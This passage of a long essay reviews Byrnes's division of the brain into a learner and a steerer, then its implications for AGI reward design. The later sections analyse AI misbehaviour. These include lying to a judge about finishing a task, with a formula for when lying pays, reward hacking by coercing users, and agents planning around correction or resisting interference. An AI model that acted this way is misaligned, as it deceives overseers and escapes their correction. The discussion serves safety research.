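For some parts of the cortex, this kind of pretraining might even be cheap. Suppose that the genome specified 100 kinds of edge detector, each with nine weights, and used 8 bits for each weight:

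100 × 9 × 8 = 7,200 bits

That is about a millionth of the human genome's capacity. Development would also need a way to repeat these detectors across the visual field, but an orderly map would make that easier. The genome's size is therefore a poor argument against inborn edge detectors, even if it is a strong one against an inborn list of all the brain's connections. But if retinal waves can train the detectors, evolution may have had little reason to specify them genetically.

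Byrnes complains that neither Zador's paper nor a 2019 paper on deep learning and neuroscience by Blake Richards and 31 co-authors considers whether the cortex might differ from the brainstem in this respect. The complaint is fair, because a newborn animal's skills do not show which part of its brain contains them. A foal that stands up within hours of birth needs some inborn competence, but all of it could be in the steerer, so evidence for pretraining has to come from the learner itself.

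### How a pretrained cortex would behave

People sometimes treat fast learning as a sign of pretraining, but a learner that starts from scratch can also be fast. Suppose that accuracy after n experiences is

a(n) = 100 − (100 − a₀)e^(−n/τ)

where a₀ is the starting accuracy in per cent and τ is larger for slower learners. A pretrained animal might start at 70% on a task where guessing gives 50%, with τ = 100. An animal that starts from scratch at 50% but has a better learning rule might have τ = 60. After 100 experiences the pretrained animal is at 89% and the other is at 91%. A researcher who tested them only then would see no sign of pretraining. The difference is clearest at the beginning, which is why a week of ordinary vision matters so much in the experiment on chicks.

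Some other tests do not depend on speed, and they also help to separate a pretrained learner from an ordinary inborn circuit.

| Test | Learner that starts from scratch | Pretrained learner | Inborn circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First use, with no relevant activity beforehand | No better than chance | Better than chance | Better than chance |
| Silencing it before it has learned anything | No useful behaviour is lost | Some useful behaviour is lost | Some useful behaviour is lost |
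| Rearing the animal without something its ancestors always saw | No response specific to that thing | A response at first, which later learning may erase | A response that usually lasts |
| Training that reverses the meaning of a stimulus | The same cells acquire the new meaning | The same cells acquire the new meaning | The cells keep their old effect, and other cells have to override it |

The monkeys' missing face patches fit the first column. Faces are an especially good test because every macaque's ancestors grew up among them, so they would have been an obvious choice if evolution had pretrained the cortex for anything so specific. The patches may still have withered, since a pretrained learner could lose what it never uses. Scanning monkeys soon after birth leaves less time for withering, and the review of face detection describes scans of one-month-olds that showed only a broad,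 unselective response to faces.

The fox odour result rules out the first column for the cortical amygdala, but it does not distinguish between the other two. Researchers could test between them with the methods Root and colleagues already have, by tagging the cells that respond when a mouse first smells fox and then training the mouse to approach the odour for food. If reactivating the tagged cells in clean air still drove the mouse away, another part of the brain would have learned to override an inborn circuit. If reactivating them now attracted the mouse, the same cells would have started with a useful response and then learned a new one. This second result would not show that the whole cortex is pretrained, but it would provide an example of the kind of circuit that should be rare or absent under the algorithmic reading.

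## Evidence of learning inside the proposed steerer

Experience also changes the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes says do not learn from scratch. Male mice that win fights, for example, become more aggressive, partly because certain synapses in the hypothalamus grow stronger. Byrnes does not think such changes make the steerer a learner too. He argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that plasticity, the capacity of brain tissue to change durably under particular conditions, is a much broader category than learning from scratch. Nearly every algorithm has variables that change as it runs. A video game keeps track of the player's health and inventory without learning from scratch.

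### Counting what experience can change

Byrnes distinguishes from-scratch learners from inborn circuits with a state variable by how many of their parameters depend on experience and by what would happen if they were larger. A from-scratch learner may have hundreds, thousands or millions of such parameters, and a bigger version would probably work better after training. An inborn circuit may have only one, and Byrnes can't see what "scaling up" would mean for it. His standard example is a connection that strengthens whenever a rat wins a fight, so its strength reflects how many fights the rat has won.

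Counting synapses would give the wrong answer, because even a simple tally may involve thousands of them. Byrnes's measure is the number of dimensions in the space of possible trained states. Suppose that experience changes N synapses according to

wᵢ = wᵢ(0) + c·uᵢ, for i = 1 to N

If development fixes the pattern u and experience sets only c, the circuit has one state variable, however large N is. Two animals with different histories can then differ only in the value of c. If experience can set every wᵢ separately, the circuit has N state variables, and the animals can differ in what they have learned as well as in how much.

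A circuit with few state variables may count some kind of event or calibrate inborn parts to each other. A learner can store things the genome could not have listed in advance, and to count as learning from scratch, it must also start out useless.

Finding a cell group in the hypothalamus that was useless at first and learned a great deal would only change where Byrnes's border between learner and steerer lies. It would count against the algorithmic reading of the division if the cell group was already useful before it started learning.

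### Mice that win fights

Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020) reported the fighting experiment in *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*. LTP, or long-term potentiation, is a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse. On five consecutive days, the team put a smaller male into the home cage of a resident male. About 23% of the 138 residents tested never became aggressive. The others fought more each day until their aggression levelled off on days four and five, and they were still more aggressive than untrained mice up to three months later.

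The researchers studied neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus that can trigger attacks even in mice with no social experience. These cells receive excitatory signals from a region at the back of the amygdala. In mice that had become aggressive, the synapses between the two regions were stronger. To test whether stronger synapses caused the aggression, the team used light to strengthen them in mice that had been living alone. After three days, these mice attacked sooner and for longer than controls, although they had never won a fight. In another group, the team weakened the synapses after each day's encounter. Those mice were not significantly more aggressive on day five than on day one.

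A counter with a ceiling would produce much of this pattern. If each win moves the strength w a fixed fraction η of the remaining distance to its maximum, then after n wins

w(n) = w_max − (w_max − w(0))(1 − η)ⁿ

With η = 0.5, the synapse has covered 94% of the distance after four wins. Strengthening the synapses with light after each encounter works like a larger η. In the experiment, this made the mice more aggressive on days two and three, but their aggression levelled off at about the same point as that of the controls.

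However, that ceiling was partly an artifact of the test, because five days of easy opponents had not revealed some difference that remained between the two groups. On day six the mice met a larger male in an unfamiliar arena, where residents are normally reluctant to attack. The mice with artificially strengthened synapses attacked much more than the ordinary trained mice.

This is a counter, or close to one, because the mice did not acquire a new way of fighting and everything the team measured went up or down together. There may be more than one counter. *Potentiation of divergent medial amygdala pathways* (2020) reports that attacking strengthens two other pathways from the amygdala, one that controls how long attacks last and one that controls how often they occur. Caltech's *How aggression leads more aggression* adds that the changes behind aggression training probably occur at several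 sites. A few counters are still very different from thousands of independent weights.

Testosterone also affects this learning. Stagkourakis and colleagues gave testosterone to six mice that had stayed peaceful throughout training, and all six began to attack, whereas none of six untreated mice did. The treatment also allowed social encounters to strengthen the synapses. But it raised testosterone to more than twice the average level in trained, aggressive males, so the experiment does not show how much of the natural variation is due to testosterone.

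The result does raise a problem for Byrnes's assignment of the amygdala to the learner. The strengthened synapses connect the amygdala to the hypothalamus. When the researchers activated the amygdala cells with light, even socially inexperienced mice attacked in their first encounter, so the connection had a specific effect before the mice had any practice at fighting. Artificial stimulation shows what the connection can do, but not whether the amygdala cells would fire at the right moment without learning. The fox odour experiments provide stronger evidence that part of the amygdala has an inborn function, because silencing the cells removed a natural reaction.

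### Rats that have run short of salt

Rats that have repeatedly been short of salt want more of it later. Byrnes attributes this to a hypothalamic circuit that raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages, citing *Water deprivation-partial rehydration induces sensitization of sodium appetite* (Pereira-Derderian, Vendramini and colleagues, 2016). The experiment supports a weaker claim. The researchers repeatedly deprived rats of water and then let them rehydrate only partly. Afterwards, the rats drank more salt solution, both spontaneously and when they needed salt. By the end of the third round, the activity of three genes in the hypothalamus had risen by 43%, 60% and 159%. The genes belong to two chemical signalling systems that help to regulate the body's fluids. The researchers report that these changes were associated with the stronger appetite, but they did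 not identify a circuit or show that the genes caused the rats to drink more.

The behaviour is consistent with a simple count of past salt shortages. The rats already had an appetite for salt, and experience made it stronger. A rat that has run short several times probably lives somewhere with little salt, so storing such a count could be useful. But the effect of past shortages may not be limited to salt. In *Short-term cross-sensitization of need-free sugar intake*, rats with a history of sodium depletion also drank more sugar water, although they had never tasted it and were neither hungry nor thirsty. The effect appeared in the first two of five daily tests. It did not occur in rats that had not drunk salt solution after the depletion, so the shortage alone was not enough. This suggests that some drinks became more rewarding, in addition to any count of salt shortages.

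Inheritance also makes a difference. Pereira-Derderian and colleagues tested a strain of rat that is born with one of the two signalling systems unusually active and develops high blood pressure. Its daily salt intake did not change after the same treatment. The dial may already have been near its maximum, but these rats could differ from the others in many ways. None of these findings gives Byrnes a reason to move the border between the learner and the steerer, because the genome could anticipate anything rats learned through a few such dials.

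### Eight numbers or a thousand

The superior colliculus, where the mouse's reaction to the overhead disc begins, also directs the eyes. According to Byrnes, it keeps maps of vision, sound and eye movements aligned so that the animal looks directly at the source of a flash or a noise. The maps can correct themselves when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that if the eyes jump towards a movement and the target is still off centre, the miss acts as an error signal and shifts a map slightly. He suggests that the system might have eight adjustable parameters, but says he doesn't know the details.

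The number eight makes sense if one map stays fixed and each of the others needs a scale s and an offset o in both directions:

x′ = s₁x + o₁
y′ = s₂y + o₂

That is four numbers for each of two maps.

Knudsen and colleagues studied this kind of adjustment in barn owls, which hunt by sound. They reared owls with prisms that displaced the view, and the midbrain map of auditory space shifted to match. The shift does not show whether the map has a single adjustable offset or many points that are relearned separately. A prism that displaces the whole view by an angle d requires the same correction everywhere, so both kinds of map would end up shifted by d.

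A prism covering only half the field of view would distinguish between them. Let horizontal position run from −1 to 1, and suppose that everything to the right of 0 is displaced by d while everything to the left stays where it was. The best correction that one scale and one offset can produce is

correction(x) = d/2 + (3d/4)x

For a displacement of 20 degrees, this leaves a root-mean-square error of 5 degrees across the field and an error of 10 degrees on each side of the boundary. A map that could adjust point by point would have almost no error, except perhaps at the boundary. If an owl's error fell that low, Byrnes's guess of eight parameters would be far too low for its midbrain.

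Even then, the map might not be a from-scratch learner. It would meet only one of Byrnes's two criteria, because it would have many adjustable parameters but would gain little from being larger. Extra neurons could align sound and sight more precisely, but they would not give the owl a new skill. The number of parameters cannot settle the question, because a calibration can have a thousand of them. The best reason to call the map a calibration would be that it was roughly right before any visual correction and experience only refined it. If it were useless until vision had trained it, Byrnes would have to accept a from-scratch learner in the midbrain and revise his division of the brain.

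A similar question arises about the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, where Mederos and colleagues found the lasting change in mice that had learned to ignore a harmless shadow. If the change reduces the reaction to every shadow, the learner has lowered a single number that sets the strength of the reaction. If mice still flee from a shadow of a different size or speed, the nucleus must store more than one number or receive a signal from elsewhere about which shadow the mouse is seeing.

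### Telling males from females

A harder case involves the same part of the hypothalamus as the fighting experiments. In *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, Remedios and colleagues (2017) recorded which neurons there were active when a male mouse met another mouse. Male and female visitors activated distinct groups of neurons in experienced males, but overlapping groups in inexperienced ones. The groups separated gradually as the inexperienced males gained social and sexual experience. Males that could investigate the visitors but not mount or attack them did not develop separate groups.

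A simple counter does not explain this, because experience changes which neurons respond, not just how strongly they respond. But the genome could specify this distinction in advance, since every male mouse's ancestors had to treat males and females differently. Remedios and colleagues also found that 30 minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to promote the separation and to produce an attack response a day later. Mating gives a mouse no practice at fighting, so it is more likely to have released an inborn response than to have taught one. On this interpretation, the experience triggers inborn changes. Some of the separation may still be learned, since the recordings do not show how much of the final pattern was already specified.

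Researchers could test this by comparing these neurons across mice. If those that come to respond to males have the same chemical type and connections in every mouse, development has probably assigned them in advance. If any neuron can end up in either group, the hypothalamus is doing something closer to what Byrnes expects of the cortex. That would place the circuit in his grey area, and perhaps beyond it, because cells in this region can drive an attack before the mouse has any social experience.

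Other recordings show these neurons responding to an action that they could not have evolved to respond to. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* describes an experiment in which male mice learned to poke their noses into a port for a chance to attack another mouse. Early in training, the neurons responded little to the poke. Once the mice had learned the task, the neurons' activity rose before, during and after the poke. The review concludes that the cells' responses are constantly updated rather than fixed, as they would be in a hard-wired circuit.

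The genome contains no instructions about nose ports, so something in the brain must have learned what the port was for, but that learning may have happened outside the hypothalamus. A Thought Assessor in the learner could have used the hypothalamic attack signal as its training target, learned to predict it from the poke, and sent its prediction back to the hypothalamus. The hypothalamic neurons would then respond to the poke even if none of their own synapses had changed. We can't tell from a recording of their activity whether this happened or the hypothalamus itself learned.

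### Food cues in the lateral hypothalamus

The best candidate for a true learner inside the steerer is the lateral hypothalamus, which promotes feeding when stimulated. Older theories treated it as a switch that other regions used to turn eating on and off. But early experiments could not separate learning from performance. *Lateral Hypothalamus as a Motivation-Cognition Interface in the Control of Feeding Behavior* explains that in the study showing the region was necessary for a food cue to make animals eat, researchers damaged the region before training. The damage could have prevented the animals from learning about the cue or from acting on what they had learned.

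Sharpe, Marchant and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode Reward Predictions*, used light to silence a class of inhibitory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus at chosen moments. Rats failed to learn about cues that predicted a reward if these cells were silenced during training. Silencing the cells after training stopped a cue from producing motivated behaviour. The cells also send signals about expected reward to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region containing dopamine neurons, where the signals help to regulate later learning. The study's abstract raises the possibility that the lateral hypothalamus stores what an animal knows about the cues leading to food. Almost any sound or light can serve as such a cue, so the store would need more than a few innate settings.

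Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2021) complicated the case in *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning*. They taught rats that a tone predicted an electric shock and silenced the same class of cells while the tone played. Rats with no relevant experience still learned to fear the tone normally. In another experiment, rats first learned that a tone predicted a sugar pellet, then that a light predicted a shock. Silencing the cells slowed their learning about the shock, and they still froze less at the light the next time they saw it, with the cells working normally.

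The experiment with inexperienced rats had only four animals in each group and used a different cue and a stronger shock. A third experiment removed these differences. It used four groups of six rats, with food and shock training in different surroundings, and some of the rats saw the food cue without getting any food. Silencing the cells again weakened fear of the tone only in rats that had learned to associate a cue with food. During the shock training, these rats froze more in response to the surroundings than to the tone.

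The team reproduced the results with a model in which silencing blocks 70% of the learning about the tone, so the surroundings become more strongly associated with the shock. Whatever stores these associations must give the tone and the surroundings separate values. The model does not show where the associations are stored. Weights in the forebrain would produce the same behaviour if the lateral hypothalamus controlled how they changed.

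Byrnes's account of a Thought Assessor shows how this could happen. An Assessor in the forebrain might be learning to predict the activity of the silenced cells 0.3 seconds ahead. In the experiments with tones, the tone lasted 10 seconds, the laser stayed on for another half-second, and the shock came half a second after that. At every moment during the tone, the cells would therefore still be suppressed 0.3 seconds later, and the Assessor would have learned to predict no activity even though the shock was coming. Silencing cells in the hypothalamus could thus prevent learning even if no synapse there stored anything.

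Another of the 2021 experiments gives some support to the idea that the lateral hypothalamus controls learning elsewhere. When rats had to associate one cue with another, silencing the cells improved their learning, whether or not they had previous experience with rewards. If the cells stored those associations, silencing them should have made learning worse, so they seem to have been holding it back instead. Sharpe (2023) describes the lateral hypothalamus as an "arbitrator of learning" that favours food cues and opposes learning about neutral information. This fits the idea of a steerer that sends control signals as well as rewards.

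The lateral hypothalamus also helps explain how learned information reaches the hunger neurons. According to *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, its excitatory cells respond quickly to cues that predict food, and respond more strongly when the food has more calories. They pass the signal through another hypothalamic area to the AgRP neurons, which then become less active. Some lateral hypothalamic cells that release orexin, a chemical involved in arousal and feeding, respond selectively to food cues an animal has learned. These findings identify a route for the information but, like the silencing experiments, don't show where the brain stored it.

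The effect of earlier food training on fear learning is still awkward for Byrnes, because his model would not have led anyone to predict that learning about sugar pellets would recruit these cells for fear. There are two possible explanations. A controller with one adjustable setting could produce the effect if food training increased the cells' influence over learning about any important event. Alternatively, the forebrain may have learned to send its predictions through the lateral hypothalamus and continued to do so when the rats learned about shocks.

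To locate the memory, researchers would have to prevent synapses on these cells from changing while leaving the cells free to fire. If rats still learned about cues normally, the memory would be elsewhere and the cells would be relays or controllers. If learning failed, researchers would next teach rats many cues with different outcomes, because a learner could store twenty unrelated associations but a few state variables could not.

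If a large amount of learned information were found in hypothalamic cells that had no use before training, Byrnes's theory would need only a small change: that part of the hypothalamus would move to the Learning Subsystem. The theory would be in more trouble if the information were found in cells whose connections already produced useful feeding behaviour in untrained animals, because the steerer would then contain a pretrained learner.

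## Which objections change the argument about AGI design

If biologists found a learner in the hypothalamus, Byrnes would have to redraw his map of the brain, but he might not have to change anything he says about AGI. His argument about design rests on four premises, and none of them mentions a brain region:

1. The system learns its concepts, so they carry no labels that its designer can use.
2. Its motives depend on training signals that the designer specifies.
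3. The designer, like the genome, cannot simply name a learned concept in the reward function.
4. The same learner can work with different steerers.

Byrnes concludes that a brain-like AGI will not have human-like motives by default, and that its safety depends heavily on the design of its reward function.

### How the argument runs

A learner that starts from scratch builds a huge store of knowledge that nobody wrote. Byrnes's examples in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* range from the usual colour of tyres to whatever rules of thumb Martin Luther King Jr. used to compose a speech. A programmer can read every number in the store without knowing which ones represent tyres.

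Programmers write the reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) describes it as a tiny part of the code with an enormous effect on behaviour. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games, receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If someone swapped the signs, the same program would get better at losing. Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that a related program, MuZero, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

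It is difficult to write a reward function for the aims people care about, such as curing Alzheimer's disease or behaving ethically, because the function consists of code and the aims are abstract concepts. An untrained system does not have these concepts, and although a trained one may have them, its programmers did not choose where they are stored. Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying, which sounds wise but is the same rule as a foolish-sounding penalty for getting caught lying, because the code can impose a penalty only when something detects the lie.

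Byrnes's human evidence for the last premise comes from people with different social instincts. In *Two subsystems*, he describes high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who understood science, language and themselves and carried out elaborate plans. Such people can correctly say what is honourable, but it doesn't motivate them. These cases suggest that general intelligence can develop despite a good deal of variation in the steerer, though they don't show that it would develop with every steerer a programmer might write. Byrnes thinks that some drives, such as curiosity, are probably necessary early in training.

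He expects developers to copy the learner, add the few drives that intelligence requires, and then reward whatever they want done, such as raising a bank balance. They would add compassion late or never, because nobody knows how the brain produces it and an AGI can work without it. This is a forecast about what engineers will do, so experiments on mice could not confirm or refute it.

### Hawkins's map on a table

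Hawkins also divides the brain into two parts but sees little danger in AGI based on this picture. In a paraphrase that Byrnes admits may be a bit mean, Hawkins argues that a cortex alone has no goals and is as harmless as a map. Hawkins attributes greed and self-preservation to the old brain, and he wants to reverse-engineer only the cortex.

Byrnes largely accepts the description of the cortex but replies that nobody plans to build a learner alone. An AGI that gets things done will also have a steerer, so its safety depends on how people build the steerer, a subject that Hawkins mostly leaves aside. Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. In one chapter, Hawkins describes the neocortex's model of the world as having no goals or values. In a later one, he identifies "we" with that model and describes us as trapped in a body that the old brain largely controls, imagining a better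 future that the old brain could ruin. But a model with no values could not prefer one future to another.

The reply works against Hawkins's position as paraphrased, because his claim about the cortex is close to Byrnes's own second premise. It leaves open whether a predictor without a reward function could be useful on its own, as a map is. The suggestion that the forebrain contains an inborn curiosity circuit would also be a bigger problem for Hawkins than for Byrnes. If it is correct, engineers who faithfully copied the cortex would also copy a drive.

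### Why a reflex needs an address

Byrnes uses a biological version of the premise about naming concepts to explain the brain's two visual systems. He argues that the genome cannot usefully connect a reflex to a cortical cell whose meaning depends on learning. For example, a connection from cortical cell 417 to the escape circuit might make one mouse run from an expanding shadow and its sister run from the corner of the food hopper.

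Suppose an inborn connection could start from any of 10,000 cortical cells, and in each mouse 20 of those cells come to respond to the shadow. If chance and experience determine which 20, a connection from any particular cell will come from one of the 20 in one mouse out of 500. Connecting all 10,000 would make the mice flee from nearly everything. Inborn detectors cannot replace the learner's senses either, because many useful patterns, such as the smell of one particular tree, are too specific for evolution to anticipate.

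A program has no axons, so an engineer might ask why any of this should matter. The reason is that artificial networks have the same problem in their representations. Take a network with one hidden layer, in which g acts on each hidden unit separately, and let P be a matrix that shuffles the order of those units. Then

W₂ g(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) g(PW₁x)

Reordering the hidden units in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. All of them perform the task equally well, and the random starting weights help determine which one training produces. Someone who writes "give a reward when unit 417 is active" before training therefore can't know what unit 417 will represent. The same limit applies to the genome, which is fixed before the brain starts learning.

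Evolution faces the same problem, because the genome cannot tie a reward directly to a concept such as having many descendants. Not everyone has that concept, and the genome could not locate it in those who do. Instead, inborn detectors respond to rough cues, and Thought Assessors learn which concepts predict those responses. Byrnes says he would "absolutely" give an AGI two sensory systems as well. The steerer's system could be an ordinary classifier. For example, a programmer could make an AGI attend to speech by connecting the reward to a program that distinguishes speech from other sounds, without finding the learner's own concept of speech.

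### Objections and the premises they touch

The table lists the main biological objections and how each would affect the design argument if it were right. The numbers refer to the four premises.

| Objection | Reading it strikes | Premise it touches | Effect on the design argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution did not add a new brain on top of an old one | None | None | None |
| The thalamus, pallidum or part of the amygdala is on the wrong side of the border | Anatomical | None | None, though the learner's share of the brain changes |
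| The cortex starts with edge detectors | Algorithmic and anatomical | 1 and 3, slightly | A few simple features may have predictable locations, but honesty does not |
| The cortex starts with concepts of other people, or concern for them | Algorithmic and anatomical | 1, 3 and 4 | A full copy of a newborn's learner might bring some human-like motives with it |
| The forebrain has its own inborn curiosity reward | Anatomical | 2 and 4, slightly | A copied learner might come with one drive that nobody specified |
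| Learned circuits, such as a songbird's memory of its tutor, supply training signals | None outright, but it blurs the division of jobs | 2 | The designer's signals shape motives less directly |
| Hypothalamic cells store a great deal of learned information | Anatomical if they start useless, algorithmic if they start useful | 2 | A steerer modelled on the brain would change with experience, so its original code would be a poorer guide to motives |
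| The brain has no separable learner and reward function | Algorithmic and anatomical | 2 and 4, for brains only | The brain becomes a poor model for reward design, but programs with a separate reward function still exist |

An inborn concern for other people in the learner's starting weights, θ(0), would weaken the argument most, but the conclusion might still hold. An engineer who copied the architecture and learning rule but started with random weights would leave that concern out. The system would then have human-like motives by default only if it could not become intelligent without them. The evidence does not point to an inborn concern in the learner. The experiments on chicks and monkeys are about perceiving faces rather than caring about others, and the rodent cell groups known to organise parenting are in the hypothalamus, which is part of the steerer.

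### Does only the abstract part matter?

Although the premises do not mention tissue, anatomical evidence can affect the argument if it reveals something about the brain's algorithm. Objections about the history of the brain and its disputed borders can be ignored, along with other objections that concern only implementation. The mouse's second visual pathway is relevant because its wiring is evidence that evolution could not rely on addresses in the cortex. If anatomists discovered that every mouse is born with connections from the same few cortical cells to the escape circuit, and that those cells always come to detect shadows, the biological support for the premise about naming would be much weaker.

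Not every discovery about the brain's learning algorithm would change the argument. Marblestone told Patel that nobody knows what the cortex learns to predict or whether it uses anything like backpropagation, the standard method of sending errors back through an artificial network. He described the possibility that each area can predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model predicts what comes next. This would be a major difference between the two algorithms and might explain why people learn from so little data. With either algorithm, though, the system would end up with learned concepts that carry no labels. The same is true whether the cortex runs one learning algorithm or, in Byrnes's extreme example, 50,000.

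Arguments at the computational level can also support less than they seem to. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, asks what an agent must contain if it performs well, however people built it. A theorem by Conant and Ashby from 1970 says that good control requires a model, but on an easy task the "model" can be trivial, because an agent may succeed by always taking the same action. Nayebi describes a stronger result by Richens and colleagues from 2025. It covers agents that can observe their whole environment and always act the same way in the same circumstances. If they do well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of tasks, they must contain a good estimate of

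P(s′ | s, a)

the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. This makes it likely that a capable AGI will contain a model of the world. It does not make the model unlabelled, since a model that programmers wrote by hand, with a name for every variable, would also satisfy the theorem. The absence of labels comes from the way the system learns.

Digital hardware weakens one premise, the comparison between the designer and the genome. Each animal has to grow its brain afresh, but programmers can train one network, find a concept in it and copy every weight exactly, so the concept is in the same place in every copy. This weakens the comparison less if each copy continues to learn, as Byrnes expects, because the concept's location may then change.

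Whatever an objection's level, it is safer to judge it by whether a designer could, if it were correct, find a concept in advance or get a motive without specifying a signal for it. Few of the biological objections would make either much more possible, but present language models allow some of both.

### Language models and concepts in plain English

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of mostly human text. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that this training turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that sees the letter "a" in some context becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. People do not work this way. Someone who watches a friend skateboard learns what skateboarding looks like, not which commands to send to their own legs,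 and will copy the friend only if they want to.

The second premise is still literally true of such a model, because its prediction error is a training signal that the designer chose. But the signal does not describe any motive, and the model picks up human habits from its data. The conclusion that human-like motives do not come by default is therefore doubtful for language models, at least for their behaviour. Byrnes concedes most of this. He thinks a language model's kindness is reasonably good evidence that it is not hiding callous indifference, with exceptions for unusual inputs and for models that receive a lot of reinforcement learning. He reported small but growing amounts of bad behaviour as developers used more reinforcement learning.

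A commenter under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* also gives reinforcement learning more of the credit for good behaviour, arguing that pretraining supplies many possible ways of behaving and rewards then select among them. The commenter adds that some of these rewards come from another language model, which judges answers against a written document such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The designer can write "be honest" in English, and a network that has already learned something about honesty will apply the phrase. In Byrnes's terms, the judge is a steerer that has concepts, unlike the hypothalamus, and this is the most important difference between the designer's position and the genome's.

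It does not remove the problem with lying, because the judge can penalise only the lies it detects. Suppose that an honest answer earns H, a successful lie earns R, and a detected lie costs L. If the judge detects a lie with probability d, lying earns more on average when

(1 − d)R − dL > H, which means d < (R − H)/(R + L)

An AGI might earn more reward by reporting that an unfinished task is complete than by telling the truth. Suppose honesty earns 1, an undetected lie earns 2 and a detected lie loses 3. Lying then earns more on average if the judge catches fewer than one lie in five. Whether the judge catches enough lies over time depends on whether it improves faster than the AGI gets better at lying.

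Language models can also write the reward code. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Seno and colleagues (2025) gave large general-purpose models written instructions for how a racing agent should drive, and the models found effective reward functions for training it. This is progress on turning a description into a reward, but races are easy to measure and a bad lap does no harm. When the aim is vaguer, people may not agree on what to ask for. Developers often train one reward model on the pooled judgements of many people, and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that this may suppress the preferences of minorities. It proposes learning a separate reward model for each person.

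Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, bears more directly on the premise that concepts have no labels. Researchers can already find some concepts after training. In a simple method, they collect examples with and without a concept and look for a direction v in the network's activity a that separates the two groups. In principle, a programmer could then use the strength of the concept as a reward:

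r = v · a

This makes it possible to identify a learned concept without knowing its location beforehand. Byrnes supports the research but doubts that it can solve the problem by itself. Some knowledge may be hard to put into words, like the unspoken skills of a charismatic salesperson. There may also be millions of entries to examine. At one minute per entry, a person would need about eight working years to examine a million, though other AI systems could do much of the work. A system that keeps learning would need repeated checks, and a company that paused for them might lose to a rival that did not. Finally, rewarding the reading v · a might teach the network to raise the reading without acquiring the intended motive.

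Byrnes does not think the approach is hopeless in principle. He suspects that the human reward function itself depends on something like interpretability probes into a person's plans, a role that Thought Assessors could fill. The premise is therefore correct if it means that a designer cannot *simply* name a concept, but not if it means that a designer can never refer to one.

### Agents that learn from experience

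The argument applies much more directly to the agents that Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, propose in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that systems trained on human judgements cannot discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. Their agents would instead learn over months or years from "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results.

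Silver and Sutton recognise that maximising one such number would not give people reliable control. They propose a second neural network that converts the user's goal into a reward and adjusts it in response to the user's satisfaction. Byrnes reads the proposal roughly as follows, with g₁ to gₙ standing for measurements such as steps taken or hours slept:

the agent learns to maximise r = φ₁g₁ + φ₂g₂ + … + φₙgₙ
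the user's feedback changes the coefficients φ

The user can say "improve my fitness" without knowing where the agent stores the concept of fitness. Silver and Sutton expect that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent began making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

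Byrnes replies that every setting of φ might be dangerous. An agent could raise its user's step count by forcing the user to exercise or attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. If satisfaction counts toward the reward, the agent could coerce the user into expressing it. He calls a design with a hundred adjustable coefficients "a 100-dimensional snake pit". *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the general problem, usually called reward hacking, with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter.

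Today programmers deal with such failures by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. A defender of the proposal could answer that an agent's values will form while it is still too weak to coerce anyone. But learned values can also conflict with the reward. In Byrnes's example, a person avoids a rewarding drug because they do not want to become addicted. Some people with addictions take medicine that changes how rewarding the drug is. Both good and bad values formed early might survive in this way.

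The two sides agree that the reward function matters and that the same learner can pursue very different goals. They disagree about whether feedback can correct a very capable agent in time, and where learning happens in the brain has little bearing on that. Silver's new company is also trying the proposal in practice. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's account, says the company is scaling up reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data.

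### From unfamiliar motives to dangerous ones

The four premises do not imply that an AGI with non-human motives would be dangerous. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AI systems with alien motives could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If he is right, designers need reliable conduct in those situations more than they need to copy human compassion. Byrnes's case for danger depends on long-term goals, because an agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources and resist interference. He accepts that other kinds of goals need not lead to this behavior, but thinks that agents without any long-term goals would accomplish too little to compete.

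Another dissenting essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, objects to the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. Its author regrets the thousands of hours that this assumption led them to spend on theorems about power-seeking. The second premise is only that rewards shape an agent's motives, which doesn't mean that the agent wants reward, and Byrnes's drug example depends on this difference. The objection is stronger against predictions that an agent will be determined to exploit a loophole in its reward just because the loophole exists.

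Some evidence from the brain is also encouraging. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) argues that AI safety can learn from how a few wants keep lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. *Reward Function Design*, a companion to Byrnes's essay, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless. Both points rely on the algorithmic reading and would hold even if the wants were located outside the hypothalamus. But the control is incomplete, since people can use medicine to change their own rewards.

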